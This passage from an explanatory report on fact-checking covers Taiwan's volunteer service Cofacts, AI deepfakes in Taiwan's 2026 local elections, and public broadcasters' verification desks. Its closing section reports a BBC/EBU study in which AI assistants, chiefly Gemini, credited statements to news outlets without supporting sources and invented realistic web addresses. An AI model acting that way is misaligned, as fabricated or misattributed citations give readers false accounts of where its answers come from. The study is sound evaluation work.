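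Volunteers and professionals also chose different subjects. Professional articles matched 10.1% of Cofacts' checks on COVID-19, but only 1.8% of those on politics and parties and 1.3% of those on commercial advertisements. Other parts of the analysis suggest that volunteers gave proportionally more attention to scams. Zhao and Naaman report that the overall mix of topics did not differ significantly, but their test statistic was 0.34 for 28,048 items, whereas random variation alone would typically give about 6. They probably ran the test on percentages instead of counts, which would mean the result can't show that the mix was the same. The match rates are better evidence, and they suggest that volunteers check claims that professionals do not.

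### Nine accounts and four fifths of the replies

By mid-2021, 1,823 people had answered at least one message on Cofacts, and 1,102 of them had answered only one. One account had written about 48% of all replies, and eight others another 32.6%. Zhao and Naaman don't name the busiest account, but Lee's author biography credits her with most of the database's content.

The busiest account wrote 222 of the 363 answers in the accuracy part of the study, so the 98.8% mainly reflects the work of one practised checker and a few others, and much less what an average member of the public would produce. About 60% of the nine regulars' replies arrived within a day, compared with 39% for everyone else.

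Cofacts' published totals can make the community look larger than it is. Wu (2018), in *CoFacts*, counted 400 volunteer editors and about 150 new messages a week. Rights CoLab later reported more than 2,000 volunteers and 650 new messages a week, apparently from around 2022, but the volunteer total includes people who had stopped contributing. In April 2025, Chen found that Cofacts' website listed 12 active editors a week and about 250 new messages from some 210 people, or roughly three messages a day for each editor. The weekly figures may use different definitions, so they don't prove that demand has fallen since 2022.

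Three messages a day is manageable in an ordinary week, but Cofacts has no reserve staff for a crisis. Its response rate fell towards May 2021, and Zhao and Naaman suggest that Taiwan's first COVID-19 outbreak may have been the cause. At least one newsroom has also looked to the volunteers for extra capacity. According to Stempeck, it asked to forward all the disinformation it received to Cofacts for checking.

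To keep people involved, Cofacts awards points and titles and has given small payments to outstanding contributors. Long-standing members also run workshops, and around 20 people came to the regular editors' meetings in 2022. Unlike X, Cofacts publishes every reply a newcomer writes, but that alone doesn't keep people, since 60% of its writers stopped after one reply.

The technical side depends on very few people too. On 16 January 2026, the database used up all 16 gigabytes of memory on the main server, and the service was down for about ten minutes. Two days later, a maintainer noticed that the system had produced no transcripts for images and videos since the start of the month, because someone had accidentally changed some names while copying a settings file. Text messages still worked, but the bot probably could not match images or videos during that time. If the daughter had forwarded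 the minister's clip that week, she might have received no answer even if a volunteer had already written one.

### Money and legal form

Cofacts runs on public donations, occasional grants and unpaid work. A grant from g0v helped start it, and the Open Culture Foundation, a Taiwanese non-profit, has collected donations for it. Cofacts sells no advertising or subscriptions, and as of 2022 it had received no money from the big platforms. Membership of the International Fact-Checking Network could have helped with funding, but the network's standards are designed for organisations with paid professional staff. The team was still trying to qualify when Stempeck interviewed the founders, who were worried about long-term funding.

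Costs are low, partly because the labour is unpaid. The code and data are public, though the Cofacts dataset page requires anyone using the data to credit the community. If the team stopped, another group could restart the service with the old messages and replies, but it would have to recruit volunteers to replace the nine regulars.

Chen writes that the core team set up a legal entity in 2023, but also that Cofacts is not a legal entity and so cannot be bought. According to Cofacts, it began as an open-source project in 2016, and its core members founded an association, a non-governmental organisation, in 2023 to sustain the community. The association's Chinese name now appears beside g0v's at the foot of Cofacts pages. So a legal body exists, but it supports a community of volunteers who don't have to belong to it. Open licences protect the work from a buyer more than the lack of a legal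 form does, because anyone could keep using the existing code and data.

### Distance from the government

Cofacts' documents describe a project that citizens started, with no ties to any party or politician. In an early Cofacts notice, *真的假的、現在還不能用喔!!(肯定句)* (roughly, "It doesn't work yet!!"), the founder explained that one person was writing the main program after work and had recruited editors at g0v's hackathons. Publicity had brought in users before the bot was ready, and the founder warned them that it might take another year or two. Zhao and Naaman call Cofacts one of the most prominent outcomes of "government-civil collaboration" in Taiwan, but the documents don't support this as an account of its origin. The confusion may have arisen because Taiwan's government has worked with civic groups on other digital tools.

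The founders want to keep this distance. Lee argues that a government that gets too involved in fighting disinformation can appear to be restricting free speech. This matters particularly in Taiwan, where politics is polarised and much of the worry about false information concerns China. A ministry's denial of the minister's clip would be useful evidence, but opposition supporters might not accept the ministry as the judge. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has made a similar case from the government's side, saying that it avoids directly policing disinformation and instead teaches people to recognise common forms of manipulation.

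Some Taiwanese fact-checkers are closer to the government than Cofacts is. *Deciding What's True* (Liu, 2026), a law thesis, describes an increasingly close relationship between fact-checking organisations and the government, and examines a draft law on digital services that would affect these organisations' role. By staying independent, Cofacts forgoes the steady income that public funding could provide.

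### The connection with LINE

Cofacts is closer to LINE than to the government. LINE contacted the team after the chatbot drew legislators' attention in 2017. The company can't give users' private messages to fact-checkers, so a service that people choose to forward them to suited it. LINE gave Cofacts a premium account and free use of expensive features, including the notifications that tell users when a reply is ready. Chen found no sign that LINE influences what volunteers write. But LINE could withdraw these features, and Cofacts would then have to pay for them or wait for users to ask again.

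In July 2019, LINE also opened its own checking service. Users can browse published fact-checks or forward a message to an official account, which looks for a match among fact-checks from partners including MyGoPen, the Taiwan FactCheck Center and Cofacts. If there is no match, users can send the message to one of the partners. They can't write or edit answers there, and LINE keeps the matching system closed. The service gives readers another way to find volunteers' replies, and LINE doesn't have to produce verdicts itself.

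### AI answers and an assistant for volunteers

When a message has no human reply, Cofacts' website can show an AI-written analysis labeled as preliminary. One example is Cofacts' *成媒體公敵惹人厭?* (2026), a page about a March television report on the politician Huang Kuo-chang. According to the headline, a reporter's retort to Huang had gone viral. The AI advised readers to consider whether this wording was objective or might prejudice them, but it did not check whether the exchange had taken place.

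The AI's output in this example is a general tip about reading the news, and the daughter would not have learned from it that the minister's clip was fake. Tang's description of the output as real-time "clarifications" is too generous here. Tang also says that the team trains language models on past checks to recognise new rumours as variations on old ones. That would be more useful, because it would draw on answers people have already researched.

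Unlike an AI note on X, the preliminary analysis appears before any person has reviewed it. The label and the AI's caution reduce the risk, but a model that made more definite claims would need closer supervision.

The second tool, cofacts.ai, is for the people who write the replies. According to Cofacts's code page, it is a chat assistant in which several AI agents research a claim, verify sources and help write an answer. In February 2026, Chen said it was still under discussion and development. It uses Google's software and needs access to Google's AI models. Cofacts already depends on those models for transcripts, and in January a maintainer suspected that an unannounced update to Gemini had caused a test of the transcription code to fail.

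In *Open-Source Practices Against Information Manipulation*, a talk at a Taiwanese open-source conference in August 2026, the founder of Cofacts and a long-standing contributor explained why volunteers need help (Johnson and Su, 2026). They said that generative AI has made verification exceptionally difficult and that the same hoax reappears as text, screenshots and videos. At the project's workshops, they have met many people who are anxious about disinformation but find writing a reply daunting. Some do not start because they fear making a mistake, and others doubt themselves and burn out quickly.

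Johnson and Su want AI to be an "assistant" and not a "replacement". An assistant could shorten the search for the minister's original press conference, and a volunteer who has the recording has less reason to be afraid. But the volunteer still has to decide whether the AI has interpreted the source correctly, and then post the answer under their own username. Cofacts has no rating threshold, so if people post AI drafts without checking them, those drafts can reach users. The benefit will depend on whether the assistant brings in more careful checkers or only helps the few existing ones write more.

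### The Thai version

Cofact Thailand is a test of whether the Cofacts model works outside Taiwan. Its founders adapted the open-source code for LINE users in Thailand. The Taiwanese team helped them approach a German foundation, which funded the Thai version but not the original. According to Chen, Opendream, a Thai non-profit, maintains the software.

Cofact Thailand was still active in 2026. Its *Int’l Fact-Checking Day 2026* (2026) describes an event in Bangkok that April, supported by Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation and the Thai Health Promotion Foundation, a public agency. The Thai project has therefore been more willing than the Taiwanese one to accept state money.

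Its survival shows that the software and the general idea can work outside Taiwan, but not that Thailand has produced a similar group of volunteers. No study comparable to Zhao and Naaman's has measured the accuracy or speed of the Thai volunteers' answers. Zhao and Naaman attribute much of Cofacts' success to Taiwan's strong civic technology culture and to public concern about disinformation from China. Another country can copy the code quickly but may need years to find even a dozen people who will answer strangers' messages every week.

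## Taiwan's November 2026 elections: answering AI-made videos

On 28 November 2026, Taiwan elected its mayors and county magistrates. In Taipei, the sitting mayor, Chiang Wan-an of the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), faced Puma Shen, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) and a long-standing critic of Beijing. During the campaign, fake videos and recordings of Shen spread on Threads, Facebook and TikTok, where posts are public, unlike those in the private LINE groups that Cofacts serves. Fact-checkers, journalists, police, prosecutors and two ministries all responded within a few weeks of each other.

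### The 23-second video

The best-known fake, about 23 seconds long, showed a man who looked like Shen breathing out white smoke and who seemed dazed. Some accounts added a caption claiming that an old video of Shen taking drugs had surfaced. Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026) describes how Fact Link, a Taiwanese fact-checking group, investigated it.

Ma Li-hsin, Fact Link's head of investigations, at first noticed only that the man did not look much like Shen. The team then found the source, a video in which a Chinese internet user inhales something, breathes out smoke and appears intoxicated. The two videos had the same background and small details. Fact Link concluded that someone had put Shen's face on the Chinese user's body and made minor adjustments with AI. At Fact Link's request, Hsu Chih-chung, a professor at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University who works on detecting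 AI-made images, examined the Shen video and confirmed that AI had generated part of it.

The original video is stronger evidence than traces of AI, because readers can compare the two videos themselves but have to take an expert's word about the traces. The original proves that the man in the footage was not Shen. No fact-check could prove that Shen had never taken drugs, but the fake video was the only evidence offered that he had. Shen denied the claim and took legal action, according to an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (洪, 2026, *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*).

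Fact Link also looked at the accounts that first spread the video. One had posted malicious deepfakes before, one was located in China, and one specialised in AI-made political memes. Another, on Threads, had a matching Instagram account with no followers. These are good reasons to distrust the accounts, but they don't show who made the video.

A man in Taipei had already tried the same smear, so not every fake of Shen came from China. In October, the Taiwanese news channel SETN reported that he had combined a photo of Shen with pictures of naked women in what looked like a drug scene. The man confessed, deleted the post and published an apology, and prosecutors deferred the charges after Shen forgave him.

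| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October | Prosecutors defer charges over the earlier faked image |
| Unknown, by 8 November | Accounts on Threads, TikTok and Facebook post the 23-second video |
| Unknown, by 8 November | Fact Link publishes its finding, including Hsu's check |
| 8 November | Radio Free Asia reports the finding |
| 25 November | Newtalk reports that journalists have found the video to be the most widely spread fake in a larger campaign |
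| 28 November | Election day |

Radio Free Asia doesn't date the first post or Fact Link's report, so how long the rebuttal took is unclear from its account. The rebuttal was public at least 20 days before the vote, which gave it time to circulate. The number of people who saw the video before the rebuttal was published is unknown.

The technique had also been used before. Ma told Radio Free Asia that forgers often take existing footage and change the face or voice. In the 2024 presidential race, for example, a doctored video showed Lai Ching-te, now president, praising two rivals whom he had criticised in the original. A Taiwan FactCheck Center report from late 2024, whose author has the same name as Fact Link's head of investigations, described large numbers of such videos, including some targeting Shen, on TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin. Some people then quoted the invented remarks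 as real, so a checker who had exposed the video still had to deal with the quotations.

### The investigation by BBC Verify and The Reporter

In the last days of the campaign, BBC Verify, the fact-checking team of Britain's public broadcaster, published a joint investigation with The Reporter, an independent Taiwanese news outlet. According to 洪, they found that a network linked to China had published more than 500 fake videos about the DPP. Most had the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts with that name. The videos had collected tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half of them in the four months before the election.

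Some videos claimed that President Lai held a US green card and would abandon Taiwan if war broke out, which his office denied. Others showed him in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes. Videos of the former president Tsai Ing-wen showed her dancing and revived an old rumour that her doctorate from the London School of Economics was fake, although the university had confirmed the degree in 2019. The network portrayed some KMT candidates more favourably, including Ko Chih-en, and invented a classroom fight between her and Shen.

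A fact-checker can answer the story about the green card, but a video of a president in a McDonald's uniform is mockery that few viewers would take for real footage. The total of 500 is therefore a better measure of the campaign's size than of the number of deceptions. The view counts are also hard to interpret, since one person may watch many videos and some viewers may live outside Taiwan.

Several kinds of evidence connect the network with China. Some of the accounts had ties to a Chinese company called Borderless. This is the most specific evidence, but its strength depends partly on an earlier accusation by Taiwan's own National Security Bureau that Borderless had conducted influence operations. Many accounts that claimed to be in Taiwan used simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan, and their location data mostly pointed to the mainland or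 Hong Kong. The accounts also posted mainly during office hours. Experts reasonably took this as a sign of professional work, but it doesn't show where the office is, because Taiwan and China share a time zone.

Together these clues make a Chinese operation likely, but they are much weaker evidence of who ordered or paid for it. Beijing has previously denied interfering in Taiwan's elections or spreading disinformation, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026).

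*China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes an article on a Chinese content farm, a website that publishes cheap material in bulk. Someone had left part of an AI prompt in the text, with instructions to produce a version in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers, in no more than 500 words. The line disappeared within two minutes, but a team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the article's editing history. This is direct evidence of an attempt to reach Taiwanese readers with AI-written text, though it concerns a different operation from the one behind the videos.

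### What the official counts measure

The National Security Bureau, Taiwan's top intelligence agency, told legislators in October that China had spread more than 2.5 million pieces of "disputed or false" information about Taiwan in the first nine months of 2026. That was about 48% more than the 1.69 million it counted in the same period of 2025. AsiaOne reports that the bureau blamed content farms, fake accounts, AI-made videos and coordinated floods of comments.

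The 2.5 million figure counts disputed content, not all of which has been proven false, and it doesn't separate new claims from copies of old ones. The increase may reflect more posting, better detection or both. It is also hard to decide what counts as Chinese content. AsiaOne mentions an investigation by the news agency Reuters and the Taipei research group IORG, which found that Chinese state media increasingly amplify Taiwanese critics of the DPP. A Taiwanese politician's sincere opinion can therefore become part of a Chinese campaign.

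The bureau's figure works out to roughly 9,000 items a day. *2025 in Review* (Chen and Ho, 2026) reports that the Taiwan FactCheck Center produced a little over 540 fact-checks in 2025, or about ten a week. The gap is large, but one rebuttal can answer thousands of copies if claim matching works. The number of distinct claims would therefore be far more useful than the number of messages for planning a fact-checker's workload.

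Chew (2026), in *Tackling doubt and distrust*, reports that police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by 16 November. Judicial authorities were investigating 145 of these further, with 193 Taiwanese suspects. Smears against candidates and people close to them were the most common type. Other cases involved invented opinion polls, false voting information, rumours of fraud, and people posing as candidates, news outlets or government agencies. The number of cases rose rapidly in October and November, as one would expect close to an election.

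When reporters asked whether the election disinformation came from China, Kuo Shih-chieh, deputy head of the National Police Agency, said the origin was hard to determine because perpetrators use virtual private networks, which hide where a user is connecting from. He also said that foreign forces were using disinformation to interfere in the elections, and police found that a high proportion of other fake posts, unrelated to the vote, came from overseas addresses. But the 251 cases don't measure Chinese activity, because they depend on what people report and what police pursue. A case can go to court only if investigators find someone they can charge, who will usually be in Taiwan.

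A third official figure is the number of Threads accounts Taiwan flagged to Meta, which Reuters' *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) reported as nearly 2,700. Almost all were less than four months old, and many seemed to have been created in batches. Government reports identified most of them as Chinese. Meta then removed them all, according to 洪. The removals suggest that Meta found something wrong with the accounts, but not necessarily that it agreed with the government about who ran them. They also don't show how much of the operation the government missed.

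Some of the material would be difficult to count under any system. In mid-October, posters praising Shen appeared across Facebook fan pages, and a city councillor from another party implied that Shen's campaign had paid for them. Chew cites the posters as a possible example of "fake support", which can make a candidate look dishonest. Similarly, an image styled as a film poster showed Chiang as a gunman eliminating three opponents, and his office had to go to the police and deny making it. A fact-checker may be able to find out who made such an image, but it contains no factual claim to correct.

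### Removing fakes by law

Taiwan amended its election law in 2023 to deal with deepfakes. In *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, Lin (2026) explains the procedure in Article 51-3. A candidate who appears in a suspicious recording asks the police for a forensic examination. If the police confirm that it is a deepfake, the candidate can demand that platforms remove it within two days, and the Central Election Commission can fine those that don't. At the start of October 2026, Lin called the law largely ineffective because nobody had used its official channels to report an election deepfake in three years.

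Shen's campaign began using them that month. It reported a Threads post on 30 October, and the post was gone the next day. On 5 November, a Facebook video imitating Shen's voice was removed faster. SETN's *AI深偽沈伯洋聲音！數發部與Meta「73分鐘」通報＋下架假訊息* (2026) gives the campaign's account. After getting the police report, the campaign submitted it through the digital ministry's website at 11:43. The ministry checked the request within three minutes and passed it to Meta, which removed the video at 12:56, 73 minutes after the submission.

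This was very quick, but the 73 minutes don't include the time the campaign took to find the video or the police took to examine it, so they can't be compared with the hours that notes take on X, which researchers measure from the original post. Unlike a rebuttal, removal stops new people from seeing that copy, but people who have already seen it learn nothing unless somebody tells them.

The state also prosecuted people who spread fakes. On 20 November, prosecutors in Taoyuan charged a 49-year-old man with forwarding a fake recording that suggested Shen had used drugs and taken kickbacks on arms purchases. SETN's *快訊／深偽沈伯洋音頻！桃園男「沒查證就轉發」桃檢火速起訴求刑1年* (2026) reports that he had not checked the recording and that prosecutors asked for a one-year sentence. 周's *遭AI深偽「利用美軍購收回扣」 沈伯洋提告、提醒「轉傳也有刑事責任」* (2026) reports that Shen had warned voters in late October that forwarding such clips could also be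 a crime. He said that many of them came from outside Taiwan but that Taiwanese people forwarded them.

Prosecution may make people more careful. But it punishes the people Taiwanese courts can reach, who may have believed the recording, and not its makers abroad. A rebuttal is a better response to an honest mistake than a prison sentence, at least when someone forwards a clip once and corrects it after learning the truth.

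### A government judging claims about itself

Taiwan's government had an older and gentler method, in which ministries quickly answered rumours with short messages that were easy to share. This works best when a ministry knows the answer, as the health ministry would with the fake clip of its minister.

The objection to a ruling party judging claims about itself is that a minister may deny an embarrassing story that is true. Others can still examine the original claim after a quick denial, but removing it makes that harder. The ministries and police that handled Shen's complaints belong to a government led by his own party.

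Article 51-3 limits the problem because police decide whether someone manipulated a recording, which is a narrower question than whether an accusation is true. The interior minister, Liu Shyh-fang, also invited candidates in general to submit suspicious recordings, SETN reported. If the police apply the same test to everyone, a KMT candidate should get the same help.

A dispute from July shows the limits of even this narrow test. Wei Chun-yu, a satirist affiliated with the KMT, released a video about a cooking-oil safety scandal with narration that sounded like President Lai. Some suspected that AI had produced the voice, and critics questioned whether the video was legal. Chiang then acknowledged that he had asked Wei's team to help make it and told Lai's government to direct its complaints at him, according to SETN. Police can examine whether the voice is artificial, but whether satire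 may imitate a president's voice is a free-speech question that the president's own government is badly placed to settle.

### The fact-checkers' money and independence

Independent fact-checkers can avoid this conflict only if readers believe they are independent. The Taiwan FactCheck Center asks readers for donations on its website, where it also publishes research such as Li (2024), *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, on AI videos in the 2024 presidential race. The Center's partnership with Meta gives it some distance from the government but ties part of its income to a company whose platforms carried many of the fakes.

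The Center has a record of criticising more than one side. Chen and Ho, who work there, write that during the 2025 dispute over budget cuts, the Center found politicians in every camp emphasising the figures that suited them. That year it published 85 long explanatory articles and 46 videos, one of which passed a million views. These are the Center's own descriptions, but anyone can read the published checks and judge whether they treat the parties evenly.

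Critics could point to a personal connection between Shen and the Center. In March 2023, the Taiwan FactCheck Education Foundation, which is linked to the Center, invited Shen and three other guests to speak after a film screening. The Center's report of the event identifies Shen as an associate professor of criminology and Lo Shih-hung, the foundation's chair, as a professor. One panel appearance, when Shen was still an academic, is weak evidence of bias. Such connections are hard to avoid because Taiwan has few specialists in disinformation, and some move between research, fact-checking and politics.

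A KMT supporter could accept Fact Link's finding on the 23-second video without trusting the group's motives, because Fact Link showed readers the original footage and had an outside academic check the result. Radio Free Asia doesn't mention who funds Fact Link, which readers would still want to know when there is no original footage to compare.

### After the vote

Chiang won by about 53.8% to 45.6%, according to a partial count covering most polling stations, reported in Inquisitr's *Taipei Mayor Chiang Wan-an wins another term as Puma Shen concedes* (2026). Some surveys in the preceding weeks had shown Shen level or slightly ahead, but the difference does not establish that the videos affected the result, because polls can be wrong and Taipei has not elected a DPP mayor since 1994. The Straits Times' *Taipei mayor re-elected in tight race; opponent Puma Shen concedes defeat* (2026) offered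 a more ordinary explanation, that Chiang had kept the support of the city's older and more conservative voters.

Although the network attacked the DPP as a whole, the party was leading elsewhere, in Taichung and several KMT-held areas, and was on course to win the island-wide popular vote for the first time since 2014, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's ruling DPP concedes Taipei race, gains key cities* (2026). These results don't rule out an effect, because the DPP might have done better without the videos. Shen was also targeted more often than most candidates.

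A week after the vote, the research group Doublethink Lab released figures on suspected China-linked Threads accounts. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported that most of the accounts criticised the DPP and that posts from 100 of them had drawn more than 25 million views, an average of more than 250,000 per account. At least some of the campaign therefore reached a large audience, but view counts don't measure whether it changed anyone's vote.

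The rebuttals are just as hard to assess. After the 2024 presidential election, the Australian think-tank ASPI concluded in *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* that Chinese interference probably had minimal impact, and gave much of the credit to Taiwan's civil society. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, also credited local media, election authorities and fact-checkers, including for "prebunking", or warning people about a falsehood before they encounter it. The election commission tried something similar in November 2026 with advertisements about deepfakes.

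These explanations are plausible, but Simon and Altay would predict a small effect on votes even without any rebuttals. To find out whether the rebuttal made a difference, researchers would have to compare people who saw both the Shen video and Fact Link's rebuttal with similar people who saw only the video, and ask both groups what they believed and how they voted. Publishing a rebuttal within minutes would not by itself show that it had protected an election.

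Some of the experts Chew interviewed worry less about votes than about trust. They think the aim is often to leave people tired, divided and doubtful about democracy. On election night, Shen conceded less than four hours after voting ended. Some supporters shouted that he hadn't lost, but he asked them to accept the result and trust Taiwan's democracy.

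## Public broadcasters: verification desks and tests of AI assistants

Public broadcasters can put far more paid staff on a false claim than Cofacts or Taiwan's small fact-checking groups can. BBC Verify, which worked with The Reporter to investigate the fake videos of Taiwanese politicians, launched in May 2023 with about 60 journalists. It brought together teams that had worked separately on fact-checking, data, disinformation and open-source investigation (research using public material such as satellite images and social media posts).

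### How a verification desk works

If the fake clip of the health minister reached BBC Verify, its journalists would look for the earliest copy and search the web for matching still frames, which often leads to the original footage. The BBC may have filmed the press conference, and its health correspondents know whom to call at the ministry. Clips from wars and disasters take longer to verify. Journalists match buildings and hills with satellite images to work out where someone was filming, use shadows and weather records to estimate when, and try to contact the person who posted the clip.

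The desk publishes articles, explains its evidence on television and radio, and has run a live page of checks since June 2025. Broadcasting solves part of the problem of getting fact-checks to the public, because the evening news reaches people who would never look one up.

A verification desk can't stop the rest of a newsroom from making mistakes. After the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza in October 2023, a BBC correspondent speculated on air that an Israeli strike had caused it, and the BBC later accepted that it was wrong to speculate. BBC Verify examined the footage and the crater and gave a more useful answer, that the evidence was inconclusive, but only after the speculation had aired.

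Broadcasters also share checks through the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance with 113 members in 56 countries. Its members have exchanged news footage for decades, and its news service verifies eyewitness videos before offering them to newsrooms. If the service has confirmed where and when someone filmed a flood, a broadcaster in another country doesn't have to repeat the work. Some members also publish joint investigations through a newer network, Eurovision News Spotlight. Each newsroom still has to decide whether to rely on a colleague's check and explain it in its own language.

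### Effects on knowledge and trust

People who watch public broadcasters' news tend to know more about current affairs, but they may have known more to begin with. In *Auntie Knows Best?*, Soroka and colleagues (2013) tried to separate the two explanations by using survey data from several countries to compare public news viewers with otherwise similar commercial news viewers. Public news had a positive effect on knowledge overall, but not in every country. The differences seemed related to a broadcaster's legal independence, its share of public money and the size of its audience. Matching can account only for traits the survey measured, so a difference in curiosity, for example, could still explain part of the result.

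A natural experiment in Italy gives stronger evidence of cause, though on a different question. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) examines the spread of Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels in the early 1980s. Some towns received the channels years before others because of where the transmitters stood, not because of viewers' choices. People with early access were later more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party, and those who had watched as children did worse on cognitive tests as adults. The study shows that the kind of television available can have lasting effects, but not that public news makes people better informed. Neither study covered verification desks.

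The EBU reports that public broadcasters' news is the most trusted in 30 of 33 European media markets. This doesn't show that watching public broadcasters makes people more trusting. Overall trust in news fell to 37% in a Reuters Institute survey cited in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news. The regulator Ofcom found that the BBC still dominates as a news source in Britain, according to Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026).

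### Funding and political pressure

British households pay for the BBC through a licence fee, which they owe only if they watch live television on any service or use the BBC's iPlayer. A royal charter sets out how the BBC is run, regulated and funded, and the current one expires at the end of 2027. A ten-year charter protects the BBC from a yearly argument about its budget, but ministers set the fee, and in 2022 they froze it for two years when prices were rising quickly.

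The BBC's next charter is still under negotiation. *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), from the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, warns that fewer people are paying the licence fee and that the BBC faces "managed decline" without change. *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026), from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, argues that any new duties, such as teaching media literacy, need matching funding or an admission that the BBC will do less elsewhere.

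One option is to charge people who only use streaming services. C21Media's *UK streaming customers reportedly face paying BBC licence fee under government plan* (2026) describes reports that customers of Netflix, Prime Video and Disney+ might have to pay whether or not they use the BBC. Priestley's *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Ampere Analysis that this could raise another £1.6 billion a year at current prices. It would also extend a compulsory charge to more people, and a petition on the subject drew about 600,000 signatures. Hibbs's *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that the government had not decided.

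The BBC is looking for savings. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, warned in November that further cuts could weaken the BBC's data and cyber security work and delay the replacement of old technology (Priestley, 2026, *Report warns of risks to BBC's tech infrastructure from proposed savings*). The verification desk depends on both, so its work could suffer even if it kept all its journalists.

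The United States went further and ended its main federal funding for public broadcasting. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private non-profit created by Congress, passed federal money to local radio and television stations. Congress approved this money two years in advance to make it harder for politicians to punish stations for their coverage. In July 2025, after President Trump had accused the national networks NPR and PBS of bias, Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved. CPB began to close the following month, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026.

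NPR received about 1% of its budget directly from the federal government. Many local stations, especially in rural areas, received a far larger share of theirs that way. Stations also pay NPR for programmes. The cut therefore threatened small newsrooms first. It also showed that approving money in advance protects a broadcaster only while a majority in Congress supports that protection.

### Bias and safeguards

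Critics accuse the BBC of serving the government and of holding political views of its own. The first charge has some basis, because ministers choose the BBC's chair. Richard Sharp resigned from that post in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had not properly disclosed his involvement in arranging a loan for Boris Johnson, the prime minister who had picked him. This shows that political connections can influence appointments, but not that they influenced a news report.

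In the most damaging recent case, the BBC's *Panorama* in October 2024 edited together two separate parts of Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, so that he seemed to be directly calling for violence. The director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned in November 2025. BBC Verify might well have published a rebuttal if someone outside the BBC had posted the same edit on X.

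The BBC has written editorial guidelines, a complaints process and a board, and Ofcom can rule on whether its programmes are accurate and impartial. These safeguards are stronger than those of most fact-checking groups, and two senior people lost their jobs over the edit. But the BBC apologised for it only about a year after the broadcast, once a newspaper had published a leaked memo by a former adviser. Anyone who relies on BBC Verify to judge videos has reason to want the BBC to correct its own mistakes faster.

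### How journalists graded the AI assistants

Public broadcasters have also begun to test AI assistants, the general chatbots that people ask for news and facts. The BBC and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the largest such test. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The broadcasters included the BBC, Germany's ARD and ZDF, Ukraine's Suspilne and NPR from the United States.

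Every broadcaster asked the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They entered each question in a new chat, preceded by a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Many broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test. The 23 sets of questions (Finland's Yle did one in Finnish and one in Swedish) and four assistants could produce at most 2,760 answers. Journalists graded 2,709 of these, as well as 353 answers to local questions that some broadcasters added. The main results use only the core questions.

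A total of 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- Accuracy: whether the facts were right, and whether direct quotes matched their source.
- Sourcing: whether the sources supported the claims.
- Opinion and fact: whether a reader could tell one from the other, and whose opinion it was.
- Editorialisation: whether the assistant had added a judgement that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.
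- Context: whether a non-expert had enough information to understand the answer and not be misled.

For each criterion, journalists could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". A significant factual issue was one that could materially mislead a reader. Project teams at each broadcaster then reviewed every significant issue to see whether the evidence supported it. This review should have removed many false alarms, but would not have found errors the first journalist missed.

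Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The table shows the share with a significant issue. The figures for facts, and some of those for quotes and context, were calculated from the published counts.

| | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
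| Facts, apart from quotes | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Quotes, in answers that had them | 12% | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

The 45% includes answers with a significant issue of any kind, while significant problems with facts or quotes affected 20% of answers. Gemini raised the total a great deal because it produced 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing problems. Without it, about a third of answers would have had a significant issue. Yet Gemini had the fewest serious factual errors of the four assistants, apart from quotes, so its answers were often right, but readers had no good way to check them.

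### Sources that did not support the answer

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it named a source in a way that was wrong or impossible to verify. When Canada's CBC asked how the recent Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited several statements to CBC News, but none of the five links it listed went to CBC. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers.

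The wording of the questions may have encouraged the false attributions. The BBC and EBU acknowledge that Gemini may have responded to "Use CBC News sources where possible" by writing "according to CBC News" without finding a CBC article. People asking about the fires don't usually add that request, so they might see fewer false attributions. The request is less likely to explain the missing links.

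Norway's NRK found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all invented realistic web addresses. Some of these pointed to broadcasters' own sites, which could lead readers to think that a newsroom had quietly deleted a story. When Belgium's VRT asked Perplexity about the name "Gulf of America", the answer included nine VRT links, one of them to an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012. Yle's journalists called such links "ceremonial citations", because they look like research but don't support the text.

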